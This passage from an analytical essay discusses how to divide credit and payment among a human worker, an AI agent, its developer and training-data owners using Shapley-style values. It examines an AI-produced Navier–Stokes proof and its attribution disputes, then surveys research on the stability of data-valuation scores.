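Ellerman thinks an agreement can be wrong even if everyone signed it. Only persons can be responsible for what they do. For example, a court charges the burglar rather than the crowbar. He infers that the people who work in a firm, including managers, should jointly own what they produce and owe for what they use up. H would then own the whole program and pay for M like electricity, so nobody would need to measure M's part. But this argument assumes that M is a tool. On Ellerman's principle, the people who built M would have a claim to M itself, and H would still have to agree on a price with them.

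Bargaining is one way to reach that price. In a simple model, two equally strong parties each take what they could get without a deal and split the gain. H could get 40 and the developer 20, so they end up with 60 and 40, the same as the Shapley value. But if another client offers H 50 for the same weeks, the gain from working together falls to 30, and the split becomes 65 for H and 35 for the developer. Neither party's work on this project has changed, and v(H) is still 40. The first split matched the Shapley value because the model assumed that each party's best alternative was to do this project alone.

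In most cases, though, H will pay the developer's advertised price without bargaining. Mill explained why such a price is a poor measure of contribution. Some French economists had concluded that nature contributes more to farming than to manufacturing, because farmers pay rent for land while manufacturers pay nothing for air or heat. Mill replied that land has a price because its quantity is limited. If air were scarce and someone could own it, manufacturers would pay rent for it too.

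The price of an AI agent can change with the competition even when its work stays the same. Say M costs 5 to run and adds 60 to H's work. If no other agent can do the job, M's developer can charge almost 60. If several rivals can do it equally well at the same cost, their developers have reason to undercut one another, and the price tends towards 5, which leaves H with 55 of the 60 that M adds. If the only rival is a weaker agent that adds 55 and sells for 5, M's developer can charge up to 10.

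The price is unlikely to fall all the way to the running cost. Developers also have to recover the cost of training their models, and a shortage of computing power would raise prices in the same way as Mill's shortage of land.

Prices still equal marginal products, as a supporter of Clark might point out, because H will keep adding agents until the last one is barely worth its price. Suppose a first agent adds 60, a second adds 15, a third adds 5 and a fourth would add almost nothing. At a price of 5, H uses three agents and pays 15 for them. By Clark's reasoning the agents are interchangeable, so each produced 5 and all three together produced 15. Without them, however, output would fall by 80, so the price matches the last agent's contribution but should not be read as the contribution of all three.

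Price is therefore a practical alternative to measurement when one party buys the other's services, but a market price is not necessarily fair. Heath argues that market wages are about as likely to be unfairly low as unfairly high, and there is no obvious reason why prices for agents would be fairer.

### Sharing a taxi

The sceptic's argument seems to make every division arbitrary, but people often divide things fairly without discovering who caused what. Two passengers share a taxi. Alone, Ann would pay 10 and Ben, who lives further out in the same direction, would pay 30. Together they pay 32, because the driver makes a short detour to drop Ann off. They could divide the fare in at least three sensible ways:

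| Rule | Ann pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each saves the same amount | 6 | 26 |
| In proportion to the solo fares | 8 | 24 |
| Halve the first 10, and Ben pays the rest | 5 | 27 |

A rule for splitting the cost can be fair because both passengers accepted it before the ride, it would treat them the same way if they swapped places, and neither pays more than the ride would have cost alone. They don't need to believe that some of the fuel burned on the shared stretch was Ann's. H and the developer of M can likewise adopt the Shapley axioms as terms they both accept.

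This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a division without an underlying fact must be unfair. It also lets the sceptic use the numbers to rule out some divisions. A rule that charged Ann 12 would be bad because she could ride alone for 10. Similarly, v(H) = 40 is a strong reason to reject a contract that leaves H with 30, even if no fact determines how to split the surplus.

However, the reply supports agreed rules, not claims of desert. Behrle distinguishes what people deserve from what an institution's rules entitle them to. If H and the developer have agreed to split the proceeds 60–40, H is entitled to 60 and can complain about receiving less. But if they had agreed on 70–30, the developer could not use the Shapley value to show that H had taken 10 that M really produced, just as Ann could not prove, after agreeing to pay 8, that her true share of the fare was 6.

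An agreement also binds only those who made it. The people whose work trained M never agreed to any rule for dividing the 100, so H and the developer cannot use their contract to rebut those people's claims.

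## Separating the agent from its developer, its data and its users

So far, M has stood for the agent and everything behind it. An agent can do nothing unless a company trains and runs it, and the company could not have trained it without other people's writing and code. Under the Shapley value, counting these parties separately changes what H receives, so they can't just split the 40 that H agreed to leave for M's side without involving H.

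### From one party to several

Let M now be the agent alone, and let D be the developer, which trained the model and runs it on its own computers. Neither is any use to the client without the other:

v(M) = v(D) = 0, v(H) = 40, v(M,D) = 20, v(H,M) = v(H,D) = 40, v(H,M,D) = 100.

As before, M and D together produce 20 without H and add 60 to H's work. Of the total value of 100, 40 needs only H, 20 needs both M and D, and the remaining surplus of 40 needs all three. The Shapley value divides each part equally among the parties it needs. H receives 40 + 13.3 = 53.3, while M and D receive 10 + 13.3 = 23.3 each. Together, M and D now receive 46.7 instead of 40, and H receives 6.7 less for the same work.

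H loses because the rule divides the surplus equally among the parties, and the other side now counts as two. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the simplest example. If a result worth 1 needs two parties, each gets half. If one of them then counts as two parties, and the result still needs both, that side gets two thirds.

The people whose writing and code trained the model could count as a further indispensable party. The three parties behind the agent's work would then receive 16.7 each, leaving H with 50. In general, if n indispensable parties stand behind it, H receives

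40 + 40/(n + 1).

With nine such parties, H would receive 44. However many there are, H gets at least the 40 it could produce alone, so only the surplus is in dispute. H's side could likewise argue that it is more than one party. If H were a designer and a tester who could do nothing without each other, they would get 66.7 between them when the agent's side counted as one party.

Dividing a side into parties that can replace each other lowers its total. If the agent's side consists of two copies of the agent, either of which could do the whole job, each copy gets 16.7, so together they receive only 33.3 and H gets 66.7. The total rises when the parties need each other, as an agent and its developer do.

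### Grouping the agent with its developer

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for contributors who belong to groups. It averages marginal contributions only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another. If M and D form a group, four of the six possible orders remain:

| Order of arrival | H adds | M adds | D adds |
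|---|---|---|---|
| H, M, D | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| H, D, M | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| M, D, H | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| D, M, H | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Owen's rule leaves out the two orders in which H arrives between M and D. H adds only 40 in those orders, which is why H's Shapley value fell to 53.3. Without them, H gets 60 again, and M and D split the remaining 40. If the data owners joined the group too, its three members would get 13.3 each, and H would still get 60.

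M and D get equal amounts only because in the example each is worthless without the other. If D, the developer, also had an older agent that could bring H's program to 70 but produce nothing for the client by itself, the group would still get 40. D's share would rise to 27.5 and M's would fall to 12.5, because D could have offered H something without M.

The Owen value therefore protects H from changes in how the other side counts its members, but someone has to decide who belongs to the group. The data owners may not want to belong, because they receive 23.3 instead of 13.3 if they stand apart while M and D form a group. In that case, M and D get 11.7 each and H's share returns to 53.3. The coders who sued over GitHub's assistant Copilot, for example, are unlikely to have described themselves as members of GitHub's side.

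### Putting the developer before the agent

One could also object that the Shapley value averages over orders that could not happen. A developer must exist before its agent does, so perhaps only orders in which D arrives before M should count. That leaves three orders: D, M, H; D, H, M; and H, D, M. M adds 20, 60 and 60 in these orders, an average of 46.7. H averages 53.3, and D gets nothing because it adds nothing in any of them.

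This result is odd, since nothing on the agent's side works without the developer. It arises because a marginal contribution goes to whoever completes a set of indispensable parties, and D never completes one. If M always came before D, D and M would swap figures. If the data owners were added at the start of the sequence, they and D would get nothing, and M and H would get 50 each.

A rule meant to respect history thus gives all the credit to the last party to arrive on the agent's side. Burnat and Davidson describe a more flexible method, the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, which combines an order of precedence with adjustable weights. They consider it appropriate when there are reliable records of what was derived from what, and when originals and derivatives should keep separate credit. The method cannot verify the order the parties report, and someone still has to choose the weights.

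The results so far are:

| How the parties count | H | Agent M | Developer D | Data owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and developer as one party | 60 | 40 for both | (in M's share) | not counted |
| Agent and developer separately | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | not counted |
| Agent and developer as a group (Owen value) | 60 | 20 | 20 | not counted |
| Developer always before the agent | 53.3 | 46.7 | 0 | not counted |
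| Agent, developer and data owners separately | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

All the parties could accept these values of v and still disagree about whether the agent contributed 16.7 or 46.7.

### Who should count separately

H has a good argument for treating M and D as one party or as a group. If the developer rented its computers from another firm and that firm counted as a contributor, H's share would fall, even though that arrangement was entirely the developer's business. People who sell something together usually make one offer and divide the price afterwards. For the same reason, H should not gain by listing an assistant separately.

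This argument does not apply to the data owners, who never agreed to sell anything with the developer. Their case is difficult because the last row counts millions of people as one party. There would be no model without their training data, but removing any one writer would probably make no noticeable difference, much as no single worker made a difference to Behrle's magical house. A with-and-without comparison would therefore give each of them almost nothing. Counting them as one party makes most sense if an organisation can speak for them, as a collecting society does for songwriters.

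Perhaps a party should count separately only if it could have refused to take part. The developer passes this test because it can still cut off H's access. The data owners could have refused only before training, and only if they were asked. The result also depends on when the test is applied. If the developer publishes the finished model and H can run it without further help, removing D after that would change nothing, so D would get 0 and M would get 40. But if "without the developer" means that the developer had never existed, D is as indispensable as before. Both readings are possible, but only the second gives the developer of an open model any credit.

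### Whether the agent is a party at all

It is doubtful that an agent counts as a party separate from its developer, because the developer controls so much of it. The developer can run 1,000 copies of M, and it is unclear whether those are 1,000 contributors or one that works faster. The developer can also retrain M and sell the new version under the old name, and it writes standing instructions that shape how M responds to every client. An employer can train and instruct a programmer too, but the programmer, unlike M, can resign and take those skills elsewhere.

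However, M also makes choices that nobody at the developer specified. It may pick a way to store H's data that none of the developer's staff has thought of, for a client that none of them has heard of. Crediting the developer with that choice would be like crediting a university with a theorem that a former student proved, which people do not usually do, however well the university taught the student.

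These choices show that the idea did not come from the developer's staff, but they don't show that it came from another party. A roulette wheel also produces numbers that its maker did not choose. M's choices are different because they suit the problem, which random choices mostly would not. But M gained the ability to make suitable choices when the developer trained it on other people's data. So anyone who argues that M is a separate party has to explain why this ability belongs to M rather than to the parties who created it.

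How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer can sensibly measure M separately if they can swap it for another model and keep everything else the same, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did with the modules of an agent. When people are dividing money, listing M separately mainly benefits its developer. M cannot hold money, so the developer would collect both shares and receive 46.7 instead of 40. This gives developers a reason to present their agents as independent colleagues.

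### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by the company's agents that this can happen. The company also published a version of the proof that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

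The strategy was several years old and came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. But their flow needed an external force that was not smooth, and the prize problem allows only smooth forces.

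Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, worked on removing this obstacle in their own time. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before they had a breakthrough on August 15. Late on September 7, they released a proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force.

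OpenAI had started its own effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. At the time, they were training a new model that had done unusually well on their tests. They assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any external force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

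Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model weaker than the one the agents used. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of these tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price. The developer contributed this computing, and few universities could have matched it.

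OpenAI's account supports both the view that agents are separate from their developer and the view that they are not. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try a variety of approaches, and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and added these to later prompts, including those for the group that succeeded. During the effort, they also replaced the model with a version that had been trained further, which makes it hard to say which model was "the agent".

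But the ideas in those later prompts came from the agents' own work. OpenAI's researchers say that the Euler result surprised them, and it persuaded them to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The researchers guided the agents, but the agents' discovery also guided the researchers. It would be misleading to say either that the researchers found the proof or that they merely typed in the problem.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so nobody has to divide money here. But the example of H, M and D shows how much the division of credit could depend on who counts as a separate party. Suppose, for simplicity, that OpenAI's effort and the earlier strategy were both needed for the proof and that neither was worth anything alone. If OpenAI and its agents are one party and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa another, each party gets half. The two mathematicians' combined share falls to a third if OpenAI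 and its agents count separately, or rises to two thirds if only the mathematicians do.

There is also no obvious place to stop adding parties. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, and the question of whether those solutions stay smooth grew out of his work. He probably belongs in a history of the problem, but each additional indispensable party lowers everyone else's share. Academic citation avoids this because citing Leray doesn't reduce the credit Martínez-Zoroa receives.

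### What the two users may have contributed

Buckmaster and Alpöge's claim to their own theorem is undisputed. OpenAI recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. People disagree about whether the two mathematicians also contributed to OpenAI's proof, through the choice of method or their use of Codex.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI and said that nobody had used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. He said OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations used totally different means, but the magazine describes the method of the Navier–Stokes proof as similar to the pair's. OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ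 significantly". eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts about the dispute, includes Alpöge's first impression that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published.

The resemblance between the two proofs is weak evidence that ideas passed between the teams. It would be stronger evidence if the method were more unusual. Both proofs use an external force, while most other groups were trying to make the equations blow up without one, as Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett (2026) in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. However, the official statement of the problem includes two versions with a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to its agents. Both teams could also read what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published, and two proofs that develop the same published strategy would probably look alike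 even if neither team knew anything about the other.

The rumour is a clearer case of influence, since OpenAI itself says that it prompted the effort. The rumour was also wrong. OpenAI's researchers believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only afterwards that the pair had solved the Euler problem with a force. A with-and-without comparison might still give the pair a large contribution, because without them there might have been no rumour and no proof that week. If OpenAI would have tried its new model on the same problems a month later anyway, their contribution was to bring the proof forward by a month. Either way, they did not supply any step of the argument through the rumour.

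The rumour still had some value. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Knowing that others have probably solved a problem makes it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars on it. But most mathematicians would presumably regard the rumour as a reason for OpenAI to start, not as a contribution to the proof.

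The usage data is the hardest part to assess. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether it had trained the model on these sessions. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

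OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added, "While unlikely, we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models. A company de-identifies data by removing names and other identifying details. This would protect the users' privacy, but any mathematical ideas left in the data could be just as useful for improving a model.

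One day later the company went further, telling the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it called such an influence "impossible". Those two months include the breakthrough of August 15, so the statement, if accurate, answers the most serious form of the concern. It does not cover the pair's earlier work, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts.

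The type of account and its settings might narrow the question. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model had been trained on the pair's private drafts, but pointed out that outsiders cannot trace where a closed model's ideas came from. OpenAI could let an independent auditor inspect its training records. The audit might rule out the drafts' influence by showing that they were not in the training data. If they were, the auditor would still have to determine whether they made any difference.

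In the terms of the example, the two users would be a null player and receive nothing if their data had no effect. If the proof could not have happened without the data, they would count as much as any other indispensable party. More likely, if OpenAI used the data at all, it made success slightly more probable. Suppose it raised the chance of a proof from 50% to 55%. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without the data and repeat the whole search many times. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 3,000 runs by the usual statistical standards. At several million dollars a run, this would cost billions, so nobody is likely to do it.

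### Credit for earlier work

Later work has changed how much people value OpenAI's proof, but not who did what. Howlett reports that on September 17 three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without an external force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the main problem about the equations is not. If v is the value of solving the official problem, OpenAI's agents completed the work that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had begun. If v is the value of understanding how fluids behave without an external force, the Navier–Stokes proof is worth much less, and the agents' Euler result may be the more important achievement.

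Either way, the two mathematicians' claim to credit is among the easiest to establish, because anyone can read their papers. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster credited them with the ideas that made his work with Alpöge possible. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's 166-page paper also places its construction in a line of research that includes theirs. But OpenAI's short public announcement did not mention them, as eChai Ventures points out, and far more people will have read the announcement than the paper.

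In August, three mathematicians had made a similar complaint about how OpenAI presented ten results from its Astra model. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, said that a result on packing spheres relied on a paper he had published in 2016. OpenAI replied that it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

In November, a committee of physicists reached a firmer conclusion about another OpenAI proof, this one concerning quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the committee its material before publication, and the committee checked whether the proof was correct and whether it gave credit fairly. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that the earlier work on which the construction rests was "not properly credited". This is better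 evidence than a complaint from someone who wants the credit, because the committee was reviewing the whole proof.

The review also showed why a computer-checked proof is little help with attribution. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it, but a step's validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Even the mathematical check needed people, because the theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. Someone dividing the credit would have to decide whether this made the committee a contributor too.

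Douglas and colleagues plan to keep reviewing the attribution of proofs submitted to them, with help from other experts. These experts can compare a proof with the published literature and notice if someone has not been credited. They could not have settled the question about Buckmaster's drafts this way, because any evidence would be in OpenAI's training data.

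## How stable the scores are

Suppose H and the developer agree on who counts as a contributor and which formula to use. If H's share came out as 60 on one measurement and 45 on the next, they would have little reason to base a payment on either figure.

A score can change by chance, because agents and training methods both involve randomness. The same team might score 100 one week and 80 the next. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation. A score can also change because someone measured something different, such as finished software instead of code. In that case, more runs would make both scores more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

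Scores can be noisy even for a team of two. Suppose each team's output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and the parties run H alone, M alone and the pair once each. H's share is half of v(H) + v(H,M) − v(M), so its standard error is ½ × √3 × 20, or about 17. If H's true share is 60, the measured share could easily be 43 or 77. The agent's leave-one-out score, v(H,M) − v(H), has an even larger standard error of about 28. The parties would have to run each team 75 times to reduce the standard error of H's share to 2.

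The best evidence on stability comes from data valuation, which scores pieces of training data by their effect on a model. Researchers can retrain a small model thousands of times, while H is unlikely to write the same program 75 times.

### Data Shapley

In *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), the players are training examples, and v(S) is the test score of a model trained only on the examples in S. Each example's Shapley value in this game is its Data Shapley value. For instance, if 1,000 patients supply records for a model that predicts heart disease, the values could determine how much to pay each patient.

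A player can also be a whole source of data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 22 British health centres and found that those from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the best predictor of the disease in the general population, but in the Nottingham data it did not distinguish patients from healthy people.

An exact calculation for 1,000 patients would require a new model for every subset, and the number of subsets has 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling:

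1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retraining the model and recording the change in its test score.
3. Stop when the score is close to that of the full model, and count the remaining examples as adding nothing.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

Random sampling also makes the scores vary. In *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) valued 20 images using 1,000 random orders and repeated the calculation 50 times. They used naive Bayes, which has no randomness in training, but the estimates still varied too much, in their view, for buyers and sellers of data to rely on. To reduce this variation, they group subsets of the data by size and sample more from the sizes where an example's contribution varies most. They showed that with the best allocation of samples across sizes, the variance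 is never higher than with random orders.

### Random seeds

Training a neural network usually involves chance, for example in the order in which it sees the data. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, valued 20 images, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in their seeds. For both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, the variation between runs was much larger than the scores themselves. The rankings had almost nothing in common from one run to the next:

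| Score | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

The Banzhaf value is steadier than the Shapley value because it gives every coalition the same weight. With 20 examples, the Shapley formula gives a twentieth of the total weight to the coalition of all 19 others, so an error in that coalition's test score has a large effect. Under the Banzhaf value, the same coalition has a weight of one in 524,288. Wang and Jia proved that among rules that satisfy Shapley's axioms, except possibly efficiency, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the test scores before two examples with clearly different values swap ranks.

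Stability is not enough, since giving everyone the same score would be perfectly stable. Wang and Jia also tested how well the scores identified wrong labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on one set of images (0.22 to 0.15) but worse on a set of fraud data (0.47 to 0.65).

Another remedy is to define v as a team's average result over many runs. This works with any formula, but it multiplies the number of runs needed. *f-INE* (2025) proposes statistical tests of whether a training example has a real influence despite the randomness of training.

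### Scoring a single training run

Retraining shows what an example adds on average to many possible models, but a company usually sells one particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, a method for measuring what an example adds to one particular model.

A language model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each. The gradient shows how the model's error on that example would change if each of its internal numbers, or parameters, changed slightly. The program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a small game among the examples in the batch, in which v is the drop in error on a test example. To a close approximation, example i's share is

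φᵢ ≈ η × (gᵢ · g_test)

Here η is the step size, and gᵢ and g_test are the gradients for example i and the test example. Their dot product is positive if an adjustment that helps with one example also helps with the other. In a model with two parameters, gradients of (3, −1) and (2, 1) have a dot product of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If η is 0.01, a step on example i reduces the test error by about 0.05. Because the shares are additive, they can be summed over all the steps.

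Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small early language model. The method took about as long as ordinary training, while a more exact version that accounts for interactions between examples took about twice as long. About 16% of the training texts had negative values in the more exact version. A new model trained without those texts reached the same test error in about 25% fewer steps.

The scores for one run are the same each time they are calculated, because the calculation takes that run's random choices as given. This helps people who want to divide the income from one model. But another run with a new seed could give the same text a different score. The method also starts each step from the model as it was after learning from all the earlier data, so it doesn't measure how good the finished model would have been without a particular text. The analysis of agents' logs by Jiang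 and colleagues has the same limitation.

The formula above assumes a simple training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most modern language models use another method, Adam, which also takes earlier gradients into account. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapted the formula to Adam and kept 95% of normal training speed. The new scores correlated at more than 0.99 with the actual effects of single steps, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula.

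Ding and colleagues also used retraining to value the same data under both training methods, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that the value of data depends on the training method. But the low correlation could also come from random variation between runs, since Wang and Jia found about as little agreement between runs that differed only in their seeds. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeated valuations under the same training method.

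### Which measure of success

The choice of success measure can even reverse a ranking. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the examples in eight public data sets twice, using two common measures of the same task. One was accuracy, the proportion of cases a model classifies correctly. The other was the F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected cases and so focuses on how well the model finds the cases it is looking for. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

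| Data set | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On the credit data, examples with high Shapley values when performance was measured by accuracy tended to have low ones when it was measured by F1. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the researchers estimated each set of values five times and the standard errors were at most 0.04. The Banzhaf value was steadier on every data set except Pol.

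Tamine and colleagues offer a way to check how much a ranking depends on the measure, using the fact that an agent's score for a mixture of two measures is the same mixture of its separate scores. Suppose agent A has a Shapley value of 30 for speed and 10 for security, while agent B has 15 and 20. If speed has weight w and security 1 − w, A scores 10 + 20w and B scores 20 − 5w, so A ranks higher whenever w is above 0.4. A client who is sure that speed deserves at least half the weight can rely on this ranking. If H wants a weight of 0.3 and the developer wants 0.6, they can use the check to trace their different rankings to the weight, but not to decide which weight is right.

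Someone also has to decide what very small coalitions are worth. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe a statistical model with 100 variables and 1,000 records. The standard method breaks down with fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley formula needs values for coalitions that small too. An analyst could use a different method for them or treat them as worthless. Both choices produce the same model from the full data, so the model's performance gives no reason to prefer either, but they can give the records very different values. The choice between 0 and 20 for v(M) raises the same problem.

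### The test set and the other contributors

People who have agreed to measure accuracy still have to choose the test cases. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, studied a classifier that labels each new case from the five most similar training examples. They made small random changes to the test cases, as a company might to protect its customers' privacy, but left the training data unchanged.

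Random changes to the test set moved the values towards zero, and fewer training examples had positive values. The changes gave test cases different neighbours, which spread the credit more thinly. Positive and negative contributions also tended to cancel out for cases near the boundary between two classes. Because the shift was consistent, averaging over more altered test sets would not remove it.

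Shen and colleagues corrected the scores by restoring their original spread and the original proportion of positive values. This brought the distribution much closer to the original on one artificial data set and six real ones. However, the correction requires scores from the unaltered test set, and anyone who has those could use them instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a rough comparison of seeds and test cases as sources of instability, though it ranks the features a model uses, such as a patient's age, rather than its training examples. Across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order. This rose to 37% when the split between training and test data also changed.

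An example's value also depends on the rest of the training data, so adding one example can in principle change the value of every other. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) average an example's value over many random data sets from the same source. This average is more stable, and their algorithm computes it about 100 times faster than earlier methods computed ordinary Data Shapley values. One could similarly measure what M adds on average when it works with randomly chosen programmers. That would help someone decide whether to buy M, but it wouldn't measure M's contribution to its project with H.

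### Choosing a team by its scores

Even a perfectly stable score can be a poor guide to which contributors to keep. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of training a model on the examples with the highest Data Shapley values. On ordinary data of fairly even quality, this sometimes worked no better than choosing examples at random. It worked better when some of the data were faulty, because faulty examples do harm in almost any combination.

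A single number does not show which questions an example helps with. Suppose a model has to answer two test questions. Examples A and B each have a value of 0.6 for the first question and 0 for the second, while C has 0 and 0.4. Choosing the two examples with the highest overall values gives A and B, and neither helps with the second question.

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy, NASH, which values each example separately for each test question and applies diminishing returns. If x is the total value of the chosen examples for a question, that question contributes 1 − e^(−λx) to the score, where λ controls how quickly the returns diminish. With λ = 2, A and B together score 0.91, while A and C score 1.25, so NASH selects A and C. It beat selection by Data Shapley in all the researchers' main comparisons, which included fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. It added little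 computing time, because calculating ordinary Shapley values already produces the separate values for each question.

An employer who keeps the highest-scoring agents could make the same mistake and end up with three excellent coders and no agent to test their work. This risk, like ShapleyFlow's results on choosing modules, is a reason to test the new team directly. The original scores may still be fair measures of each agent's share of the work already done.

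### What it would take for agents

An agent's score also depends on whether researchers remove the agent or only change its language model. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, studied teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, when they removed agents from teams with a coordinator, the credit was concentrated on a few agents, especially the coordinator. When they kept each agent's role but gave it a different model, the credit was spread more evenly. In one type of team, evenness was 0.58 with the first method and 0.93 with the second, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even shares. More runs would not remove this difference, because a team may badly need a coordinator without needing any particular model to do the job.

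To save money, the researchers tried asking a language model to predict how a team would do without certain agents. On the planning task, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed. Leave-one-out scores were a better shortcut, identifying the most important agents about as well as methods that test many coalitions, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. These scores are good enough for an engineer looking for a weak point, but they are not shares that add up to the whole.

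The number of runs needed for reliable shares grows quickly. Suppose one team succeeds on 70% of tasks and another on 60%. After n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n) = √(0.45 / n)

Each team needs 180 runs for the 10-point difference between them to equal two standard errors. Comparing just these two teams therefore takes 360 runs, more than the 246 tasks in METR's 2025 trial. Ten contributors can form 1,024 coalitions, and running each of them 180 times would take about 184,000 runs.

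Sampling random orders can give a rough answer with far fewer runs, since each order takes only ten, one after each contributor joins. After 200 orders, or 2,000 runs, the standard error of each share is about five percentage points. But if the full team succeeds 70% of the time, the average share is only seven points, so an error of five is too large to use for setting anyone's pay. Reducing it to one point takes 25 times as many runs, or 50,000.

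Some methods avoid repeating the computationally heavy part of each run. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how to reconstruct the model that any combination of data sources would produce, using models trained separately on each source. The reconstruction is exact only under ideal conditions, and the method still requires testing every combination or a sample of them.

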